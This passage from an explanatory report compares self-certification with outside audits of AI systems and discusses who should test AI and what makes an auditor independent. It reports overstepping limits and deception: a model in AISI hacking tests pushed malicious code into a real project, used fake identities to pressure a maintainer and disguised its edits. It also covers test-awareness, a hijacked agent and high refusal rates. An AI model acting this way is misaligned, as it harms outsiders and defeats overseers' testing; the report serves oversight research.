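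The triage assistant's vendor probably needs an outside assessor, though the correct procedure is hard to determine. Annex III lists emergency patient triage under essential services, which would let the vendor certify itself. But software that informs diagnosis or treatment is usually a medical device, and EU law requires a notified body to assess most such software. Where a system falls into both categories, the amended Act requires the provider to follow the medical device procedure. The vendor might try to avoid outside assessment by marketing the assistant as a tool for organising the waiting room, so the hospital should read the official statement of the product's purpose.

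Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply don't have to meet them unless their design changes significantly, although providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. So a private hospital could use an old version of the assistant for years without anyone having assessed it under the Act.

### Reasons to let companies certify themselves

The vendor knows its product better than any outside assessor will. Its engineers remember which symptoms caused errors in early versions and which fixes only partly worked. They can test each new version the day they build it, while an assessor first has to learn the system from documents.

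Self-certification is also faster, and delay can harm patients too. If the vendor finds a way to cut its miss rate from 6 in 100 to 2 in 100, a hospital with 5,000 urgent patients a year will miss about 17 more patients for each month the change waits for approval. After the EU tightened its rules for medical devices, certificates often took more than a year. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, largely because there were too few notified bodies to assess them all.

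Fixed costs are hardest on small firms. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) puts the cost of complying with the rules on certain high-risk systems at €23,850 to €40,400 per system, an estimate it attributes to the European Commission. At the upper figure, a vendor would need to recover about €13,500 from each hospital if it had three customers, but only about €135 if it had 300. An assessor's fee would add to this difference. Compulsory outside assessment could therefore leave the market to a few large vendors, which wouldn't obviously make patients safer.

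The scarcity of assessors was one reason the EU chose internal control for most of Annex III. According to an explanatory recital in the original Act, professional certifiers have more experience with product safety than with risks such as unfair hiring, so outside assessment should have a limited role at first. Article 43 lets the Commission expand that role later, after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

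Defenders of self-certification also argue that it makes responsibility clear, because a named company signs the declaration and can't blame an assessor if it is false. This is the weakest of their arguments, because a provider that uses a notified body signs the same declaration and stays just as responsible. In practice, though, managers might check less carefully when they expect someone else to check after them.

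### Reasons to doubt them

The vendor's knowledge helps the hospital only if the vendor reports it. The vendor's own employees decide whether the assistant meets the Act's requirements, and the vendor earns nothing from it until they decide that it does. Most of them are probably honest, but even honest engineers with a launch date to meet will tend to read ambiguous results favourably.

A company can also mislead buyers without a single false number, by choosing which test to report. An assistant that misses exactly 2 in 100 had a 4.9% chance of passing the earlier 149-case test. If the vendor runs that test on 20 separate samples and reports only the best one, the chance that at least one contains no misses is:

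1 − (1 − 0.049)^20 ≈ 0.63

The published result would be accurate, but readers couldn't tell that there had been 19 other tests. A much worse product would rarely pass by luck, since an assistant that misses 6 in 100 would succeed in only about one in 500 such attempts. Its vendor would need to choose easier patients, which is also simple to do when no outsider selects the cases.

Omissions are harder to catch than bad numbers. A technical file covers the risks the vendor thought of, so a problem overlooked in the product may also be missing from the file. If nobody at the vendor considered patients who describe chest pain in a second language, the file won't mention them, and checking the assistant against the file won't reveal the gap. An outside assessor might notice it, but might miss it if they only read the file.

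### Evidence from toys and household appliances

Direct comparisons of the safety of outside-tested and self-declared products are rare. The TIC Council, the trade association for testing and certification companies, has published market surveys of small household appliances. About one in six self-declared appliances had a fault serious enough to cause a fire or a dangerous shock, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of those with an outside certificate. The difference is large, but the association has an interest in this result because its members sell certificates. Companies that pay for a certificate may also make safer appliances to begin with, which would explain some of the difference.

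American toys provide something closer to a before-and-after comparison. After a series of recalls over lead paint, Congress passed a law in 2008 that required makers of children's products to have them tested by laboratories accepted by the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Toy recalls fell from 172 in the 2008 fiscal year to 34 in 2011. However, the commission didn't enforce outside testing against the general toy safety standard until the end of 2011, after most of the decline. Testing for lead paint had started earlier and may have helped, but the same law also lowered the legal limits for lead, toy companies had just been through a year of bad publicity, and recall numbers depend partly on how hard inspectors look.

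This evidence somewhat favours outside testing, but not strongly enough to justify it for every product. It also concerns hazards that a laboratory can measure the same way each time, such as electric shocks from a kettle. The assistant's miss rate, however, depends on which patients the hospital treats.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

One compromise between self-certification and outside assessment is for the outside body to authorise the manufacturer's own staff to do part of the assessment. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design, but it lets selected Boeing employees check designs and tests on its behalf. The FAA supervises these employees while Boeing pays their salaries.

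The FAA approved the 737 MAX this way in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a sensor gave a false reading, and software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single fault could trigger it.

During development, Boeing greatly increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface that controls the nose. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change but key certification engineers didn't. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for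 the FAA.

In 2020, the transport committee of the House of Representatives reported that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. At least four Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

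These findings seriously weaken the argument that companies should certify their own products because they know them best. Boeing's staff did know more than the FAA, but the FAA couldn't act on a simulator test that nobody had told it about.

The case also exposes weaknesses in outside assessment. The House committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nothing changed, yet the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The FAA also couldn't easily have done all the certification work itself. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told a Senate hearing in 2019 that this would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. In 2020, Congress kept the system of delegation but required the FAA to approve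 the individual employees who do the delegated work, and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them.

An AI company could end up in Boeing's position whenever an assessor relies on the company's staff to run the tests. The assessor would then need a way to hear from those staff directly, and a rule requiring the company to report every significant change to the people doing the assessment.

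### Audits that employers can decide they don't need

New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits of hiring software but largely leaves employers to decide whether the requirement covers them. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must have the tool audited every year for racial and gender bias, publish the results and notify job applicants.

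The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.7. American regulators use a ratio below 0.8 as a rule of thumb for when a difference deserves investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and still comply.

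The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the city's definition includes a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrides other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software, and only one would need an audit. An employer that says it gives the software's score no more weight than other factors can decide that the law doesn't apply.

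For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents as job applicants would. The students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching company websites, LinkedIn and Indeed. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both. The researchers also wrote to employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

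The researchers couldn't conclude that the other 373 employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool, some may have decided theirs was exempt, and others may have commissioned an audit and kept it private. The paper's title refers to outsiders being able to count the employers that comply but not identify those that don't.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below the 0.8 threshold. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall short of it. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Suppose half of 100 tools fell short, and employers published all 50 good results but only one of the bad ones. Then 98% of the published audits would be reassuring, even if every auditor were competent and honest. Wright and colleagues couldn't prove that employers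 had selected results this way, but they found their data fully consistent with it.

Gerchick et al. (2025) later found a similar pattern. They collected every bias audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although according to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of those companies used hiring software. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the 98% figure doesn't show how many audits are missing.

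In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same number and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective", partly because the city handled complaints badly. The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that officials had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. Those were the employers that most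 needed checking. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

The EU AI Act has a milder version of the same weakness. A provider can decide that its system, though on the Annex III list, poses no significant risk and so isn't high-risk. However, the provider has to document that decision and register the system in a public database, and national authorities can ask to see its reasoning. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. New York employers have no such duty, so a regulator there has no list of companies that claim to be exempt to start from.

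### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Vendors whose products have had no outside assessment often advertise an assessment of their company instead. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside certifier reviews the documents, interviews staff and samples records to see whether the organisation follows its procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

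The certificate is therefore some evidence that the triage vendor has someone in charge of safety, keeps records and has a process for handling complaints. This is useful because a company without these is unlikely to notice a rising miss rate. But the standard sets no maximum miss rate, and the certifier doesn't have to test the assistant on any patients. A vendor could measure a miss rate of 6 in 100, record the risk, have a manager accept it and still keep its certificate.

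The vendor also chooses which part of its business to certify. A certificate might cover the team that makes appointment software and leave out the team that makes the triage assistant. The hospital should ask for the scope statement and the list of controls the vendor has adopted, which must explain why any were left out. The international rules for certifiers forbid clients to put a management-system mark on a product, because buyers would take it as a statement about the product, but a company can still put the mark at the top of its website.

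The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind, even though the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, a notified body, had assessed its quality system. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never examined the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to do those things, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply. EU law has since made unannounced visits compulsory for medical devices. Annex VII of the AI Act requires the notified body to audit a provider's quality system periodically, but makes further tests of the AI system during those audits optional.

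ISO/IEC 42001 isn't a substitute for assessment under the AI Act. The EU commissioned its own quality-management standard, partly because ISO/IEC 42001 focuses on an organisation's objectives, while the Act is mainly meant to prevent harm to people's health, safety and rights.

### Where each route fits

The comparison below assumes that both the company and the assessor are reasonably competent.

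| | Company's own declaration | Certificate from an outside body |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Staff time and testing | The same, plus fees, which are hardest on firms with few customers |
| Speed | As fast as the company can test | Depends on how busy the assessors are; often more than a year for medical devices |
| Likely error | Passing a bad product, or overlooking a risk | Delaying a good product, or passing a bad one on the strength of its paperwork |
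| Incentive | To sell soon, with the threat of fines and lawsuits later | To protect a reputation and an official designation, but also to keep a paying client |

The choice also depends on how common false claims are. In the earlier example of 1,000 vendors, outside tests stopped 165 more of the 300 false claims than the vendors' own tests did, but also wrongly failed 21 more good products. If each outside test cost an extra €30,000 (another invented figure), stopping each additional false claim would cost about €182,000. If only 50 of the 1,000 claims were false and the pass rates stayed the same, outside tests would stop about 27 more than the vendors' own tests, at roughly €1.1 million each.

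Paying €182,000 per false claim would be wasteful for software that books meeting rooms. It looks cheap for the triage assistant, because a true miss rate of 6 in 100 instead of 2 means 200 more missed patients a year at a single hospital. Outside assessment makes most sense where a failure could do serious harm, the user would struggle to notice it, and the assessor can run a meaningful test. Self-certification is reasonable where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see and reverse, and also for minor updates to a product that an outsider has already tested.

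Hiring software is a harder case because the EU lets its providers certify themselves, even though a rejected applicant can rarely tell whether the software was biased. The lack of qualified assessors is a good reason for that choice in 2027, but it will become a weaker one as more assessors gain experience. In the meantime, regulators could inspect a random sample of technical files each year. This would cost far less than assessing every system, and every provider would know that its files might be inspected. The sample should include systems whose providers decided that the rules didn't apply, since New York's experience suggests that many of the problems will be in those systems.

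## Who should do the testing

Six kinds of outside assessor could plausibly test AI systems: government institutes, non-profit evaluators, commercial audit firms, academics and other independent researchers, rival developers, and insurers. They can be compared on how well they understand the technology, what developers let them examine, whether they can compel cooperation, how much work they can take on, and who holds them responsible for a bad test.

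### What each kind of tester has done

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within a government department, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, AISI put the model through simulated hacking exercises to see whether it would attack targets outside them. The model did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI could publish this finding but couldn't block the release, because developers give it access voluntarily.

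Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. In 2025, CAISI's staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. When they combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, they could take control about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one working day. The two institutes also jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and AISI reported that it was worse at cyberattacks than the leading closed American models.

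Government tests go out of date quickly. Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026) that two recent OpenAI models beat the hardest simulated network AISI had built. Once every strong model can beat a test, it no longer shows which model is the most dangerous, and AISI has to build another.

METR, a non-profit, studies what AI models can do on their own. It reviewed a 2025 report in which Anthropic concluded that the risk of its models sabotaging people's work was very low but not negligible. METR agreed with the conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning. Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI models, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. That version deceived people so often in the tests that Apollo advised Anthropic not to use it, even inside the company. Anthropic said it had largely fixed the problem before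 release. Both non-profits could do this work only because Anthropic invited them.

Commercial firms carried out many of the New York hiring audits described earlier. One of the best-known commercial audits of AI came before the New York law. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, hired the consultancy ORCAA and announced in 2021 that the audit had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler, a Brookings Institution researcher who read the audit, objected that it covered only one use of the software and left out the facial analysis that had drawn the most criticism. The auditor may have done good work within that scope, but HireVue's customers could easily have assumed the audit covered more.

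The main advantage of commercial firms is that they can hire more people as demand grows, but the right people are scarce. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a job they don't understand.

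The work closest to the hospital's problem came from academics at the University of Michigan. In 2021, they tested a tool that the medical software company Epic makes to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They compared its warnings with the records of nearly 28,000 patients at the university's hospital. The tool missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, despite raising alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Epic replied that the researchers hadn't tuned the tool as a hospital should before using it. But hundreds of hospitals were using the tool and had been relying mostly on Epic's figures. Because the university's hospital was one of Epic's customers, this was strictly a second-party test.

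Rival developers understand frontier models better than almost anyone else. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their own safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI's staff found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more questions but got more of them wrong. Anthropic's staff found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse, but that o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models. Each company published results unflattering to itself, which makes the findings more believable. Regular mutual testing would be riskier, since two companies that expect to test each other every year have a reason to be lenient.

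Insurers have barely started testing AI, but they have a good record of testing cars. American insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which in 2012 introduced a crash test where only the front corner of the car hits a barrier. Only 3 of the first 11 luxury cars did acceptably, and manufacturers redesigned later models. Insurers had decades of claims data showing which crashes killed people, and nothing similar exists for AI. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues observe that some insurers have responded by excluding AI-related harm from their policies. The researchers expect audits to supply some of the missing data. They also mention a standard, proposed by the specialist insurer AIUC, that would help insurers offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models.

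The table compares the six on the hospital's criteria.

| Tester | Expertise | Usual access | Legal power | Capacity | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Strong on security, with some classified knowledge | Early access, by agreement | None over releases in the UK or US | A limited number of important models | Ministers and legislators |
| Non-profit evaluators | Strong on deception and autonomy | By the developer's invitation | None | Small teams | Boards and donors |
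| Commercial firms | Varies a lot | Set by contract | None, unless a law requires the audit | Can grow with demand | Clients, and accreditors where they exist |
| Academics and independents | Deep in their own fields | Usually the same as any customer | None | Irregular, since they choose their own subjects | Universities and other researchers |
| Rival developers | The strongest on frontier models | By mutual agreement | None | Skilled staff, who have other work to do | Their own shareholders |
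| Insurers | Strong on pricing losses, weak on AI so far | Whatever the customer discloses | Can refuse cover | Small so far | Policyholders and insurance regulators |

Most of these testers depend on the goodwill of the company they are testing. A legislature can give public bodies stronger powers. The EU AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission conduct its own evaluation of a general-purpose model and demand access to it.

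Test results can also depend on who the user appears to be. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a non-profit lab, gave frontier models identical tasks but varied what they told the models about the user. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The average effect was small, but a developer's staff might see slightly more careful behaviour than a nurse would, which is a reason not to rely on a single kind of tester.

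### Public or private testers

Brundage and colleagues want private organisations to audit frontier developers under public oversight. They argue that government departments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and adapt too slowly to models that change every few months. They also don't want one institution to have too much power over AI. Governments will already write and enforce the rules, so having them carry out most of the audits too would concentrate that power further.

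But they don't trust the market to supply good audits by itself. They want governments to set minimum requirements for auditors' competence and independence, supervise the auditors, and punish negligent or misleading audits. Their model is American financial auditing, in which private firms check company accounts and a separate body inspects the firms. They admit that this system has had disasters, including Enron, whose auditors depended heavily on its fees.

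These arguments are reasonable, but several of the paper's authors work for organisations that already assess AI or could sell such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. The paper deserves the same caution as the appliance surveys from the certifiers' trade association.

The case for state testers is strongest where the danger involves secret information. A company can't easily check whether its model gives correct advice on building a nuclear weapon, because the people who know the answer mostly work for governments and can't discuss it. The developers' trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, makes a similar point in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), its account of how members use outside testers. The report says outsiders may be particularly helpful in specialised and classified areas, and that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments at all.

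State testers don't depend on fees from developers, and they can publish results that every buyer can use, whereas a commercial auditor may report only to the client that hired it. Brundage and colleagues themselves credit two state testers, AISI and CAISI, with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release.

Governments also choose which harms to test for, and their choices change. When the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A hospital worried that the triage assistant misses urgent cases more often in some groups of patients would get little help from the institute. No state institute could test the products of all the roughly 9,700 organisations that Cen and colleagues found in the AI supply chain.

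State institutes should test frontier models for dangers to national security, including those that only people with access to classified information can recognise. For ordinary products, private testers under government supervision are more realistic. Under either arrangement, the public needs to know what the tests are, but the US government has refused to disclose them.

### The unpublished American framework

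President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026. Its text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to do two things within 60 days:

1. Create a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
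2. Design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who will get early access.

The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to those other trusted partners, who may get it before the public does. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order also states that this part does not authorise a compulsory licence for new models.

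The White House met its 1 August deadline but wouldn't disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued to get it (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In September the government handed over 132 pages of records, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

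On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director told Protect Democracy that all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, were exempt from disclosure. They include a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The office withheld the records despite an agreement between the two sides in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

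Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other groups wrote to the president on 9 September asking for the framework to be published. The signatories ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the right-leaning Americans for Prosperity. They argued that government access to the most powerful models without public scrutiny would erode trust. A framework known only to the largest companies could also put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. Congress needs to see the framework while it is writing its own rules.

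There are good reasons to keep some of the government's testing secret. If it published its test questions, developers could train models to pass them, and criminals might learn which attacks work. The letter accepts that some parts may need to stay confidential. But the government could publish what its tests cover and what counts as passing without revealing the questions, just as an exam board publishes its syllabus and pass mark. At present, a buyer who hears that the government has tested a model can't find out what the test covered, what counted as a bad result, or whether the developer had to do anything about one, so the buyer learns hardly more than they would from one of the seals discussed earlier.

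### When a test reaches real people

Testing can cause harm too. In July 2026, AISI ran hacking exercises 122 times with seven models, which had to solve a security challenge such as retrieving protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the models internet access, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In 10 of the runs, a model took action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

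In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm. This activity began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within an hour.

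AISI accepted part of the blame. It had misconfigured some of the tasks so that no permitted solution seemed to exist, which may have pushed the model towards forbidden ones. It hadn't told the models to leave outsiders alone, and it had no system for watching the runs live. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for older, weaker models and hadn't reconsidered soon enough. But these errors don't fully explain the behaviour, which also occurred in some runs with correct instructions.

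Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the developer's account, which focuses on what the episode reveals about the model. The two accounts agree on the main facts. Anthropic counts 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, about 21%, and the tenth run in AISI's total was one of 35 involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both organisations also found that newer models behaved better in later tests, but they differ over the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic suggests that improved training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved better because they recognised they were being tested.

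The difference matters to anyone who relies on test results, because only the first explanation would make the models safer in ordinary use. Anthropic has an interest in that explanation, though it could still be right. The model's stated reasons don't settle the question. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated repeats of the incident, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for other companies' models.

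Private testers have had the same kind of accident. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during security tests built by the same outside partner. According to Anthropic, Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. The Record notes that such incidents have raised questions about liability and about what testers must disclose.

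AISI paused its riskiest tests after the incident. It tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and it had resumed most of its work by the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Its new principle is that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether" the models "behave as expected" (AISI, 2026). It also told the people affected, published its mistakes and said it planned to have METR review the incident.

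These are good rules, but AISI adopted them by choice, and a smaller tester might never have noticed the traffic. Anyone who tests models that can act on their own should have to follow similar rules, including a duty to report accidents. Less dramatic tests need such rules too. If someone tested the triage assistant on the hospital's live system, an invented patient could be queued ahead of a sick one. The tester should use copies of old records on a computer with no connection to the ward.

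### Testers nobody invited

All the arrangements with developers described so far depend on an invitation, so a company can avoid awkward questions by not inviting the people who would ask them. Outsiders sometimes find serious faults anyway. In 2023, researchers found that ChatGPT, when told to repeat one word forever, eventually printed pieces of its training data, including real people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

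Independent researchers who test AI systems risk having their accounts closed, because many AI companies' terms of service forbid attempts to get round a model's safeguards, which safety tests often require. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that it could reproduce scenes from well-known films. Researchers in the United States may also worry about laws against hacking and bypassing copyright protection. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it wouldn't prosecute good-faith security research, but a test for racial bias or missed heart attacks might not count as security research. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI, partly because it thought the main obstacles were other things, such as companies' terms of service.

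*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes treating AI flaws more the way the software industry treats security holes. Researchers would submit standard reports stating which system and version they tested, what went wrong and how to reproduce it. Developers would accept reports on a wide range of flaws, not only security problems, and promise not to punish researchers who follow published rules. A shared organisation would pass each report to everyone affected.

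The last of these proposals, a shared reporting system, would help hospitals most. A nurse might notice that a triage assistant gives lower priority to patients who write "I'm sorry to bother you" and tell the vendor, which corrects its product. But if the fault comes from the underlying model, every other product built on that model may have it too, and the vendor has no reason to warn its competitors. With a shared system, the nurse's report could also reach the model's developer, which could warn the other vendors and their hospitals.

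Companies fairly object that a criminal could claim legal protection by posing as a researcher. A careless researcher could also repeat AISI's accident with less ability to contain it. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend protecting only people who follow established good practice, while ensuring that victims can still hold someone liable. Reasonable conditions might include staying out of other people's systems, stopping as soon as personal data appears, and giving the company time to fix a fault before publishing it. Someone who meets those conditions shouldn't need the company's permission.

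### Who would test the triage assistant

No single tester could check everything the hospital needs to know about the assistant. A state institute or a non-profit evaluator should test the underlying model for risks that affect every product built on it, such as hijacking by malicious messages. The hospital can't arrange that test, but it can ask the vendor whether anyone has done it and on which version. The notified body should check the vendor's technical file and quality system, as EU law will probably require.

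Someone else has to measure the miss rate, and a university group with emergency doctors would be a good choice. The larger test described earlier needs about 1,500 urgent cases, with two doctors reading each record. At ten minutes a reading, that takes 500 hours of doctors' time, which few hospitals would pay for alone. If 20 hospitals shared the work, each would contribute 25 hours, and their combined records would provide a better mix of patients than any one hospital's.

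Each hospital should still run a smaller check of its own, because its patients may be unusual. Two doctors could review 149 randomly chosen urgent cases in about 50 hours. If the assistant missed five or more of them, the hospital would stop and investigate. This rule would catch a true miss rate of 6 in 100 about 95% of the time, and would raise a false alarm about a product that misses 1 in 100 about 2% of the time. The hospital would repeat the check whenever the vendor or developer changed the model.

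The hospital's insurer could make the shared test a condition of cover, which would put more pressure on the vendor than a request from one customer. Nurses, patients and outside researchers would need somewhere to report problems that these tests missed. The hospital should refuse any contract that forbids it to pass those reports on.

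## What makes an auditor independent

An auditor can be external to a vendor without being independent of it. Suppose the triage vendor hires an outside firm to measure the assistant's miss rate. The firm owns no shares in the vendor and doesn't use the assistant, so the vendor can advertise its product as third-party tested. But the vendor picked this firm over four others, pays it, supplies the patient records and can keep the report private. If the firm finds that the assistant misses 6 urgent patients in 100, it will probably lose next year's contract.

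An auditor is independent to the extent that nobody with a stake in the result can influence it. That depends on who selects the auditor, who pays, who sets the scope, who controls publication, who can dismiss the auditor, and what other business the auditor does with the company.

### The parts of independence

Letting vendors choose their auditors can bias audits even if every auditor is honest. Some auditors are stricter than others, and vendors can learn which from past reports or from colleagues. If vendors prefer lenient auditors, the strict ones lose business.

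An auditor is less independent when its fee depends on the result. AEF-1, a standard from a group of AI evaluation organisations, prohibits such fees. Brundage and colleagues think a fixed fee isn't enough, because an auditor may still expect favourable findings to bring more work. A fee can also be too low to pay for a real test.

A company that sets the scope of an audit can keep the auditor away from its weakest product, as critics said HireVue did. It can also set a deadline too short for careful work. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside testers of frontier models rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days.

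A company that controls publication can buy several audits and release only the best one, or release none, as some New York employers did. In frontier AI, the contracts are usually confidential, and sometimes the tester's name is too. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and publishing a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. This would protect trade secrets without letting the company rewrite the conclusion.

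Who can dismiss an auditor matters separately from who selects one, because dismissal can happen partway through an audit. An AI developer can also stop a test without ending the contract, by withdrawing access to the model.

An auditor might have ties to a company beyond the audit, such as consulting work, investments or the hope of a job. Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies they might audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company under audit and require the rest of the team to disclose any they hold.

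An auditor who does well on five of these can still fail because of the sixth. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies this idea to audits of AI agents. It grades the auditor's independence from 0, for a system or team that reviews itself, to 3, for an auditor with enforceable access rights whom a third party appoints and pays. An outside firm that the audited company pays gets a 2. The paper also grades the technology the two sides share and how hard it would be to tamper with the evidence, and the audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator would therefore get 0 overall if it used the audited company's AI model to check records that the company's system had written about itself.

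Shared technology matters because auditors increasingly use AI to do some of the checking. Suppose the system under audit and the auditor's AI each miss a given fault with probability *p*, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*. The chance that both miss it is:

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same fault 1% of the time. Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate a correlation of about 0.44 between AI judges' errors, based on a study in which nine judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent ones. At that correlation, both reviewers would miss about 5% of faults. The estimate is rough because the judges were scoring text, not auditing systems. But a hospital that has its AI triage assistant audited should still ask which AI model the auditor used, and shouldn't let a model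 from the same family as the assistant decide which patients were urgent.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

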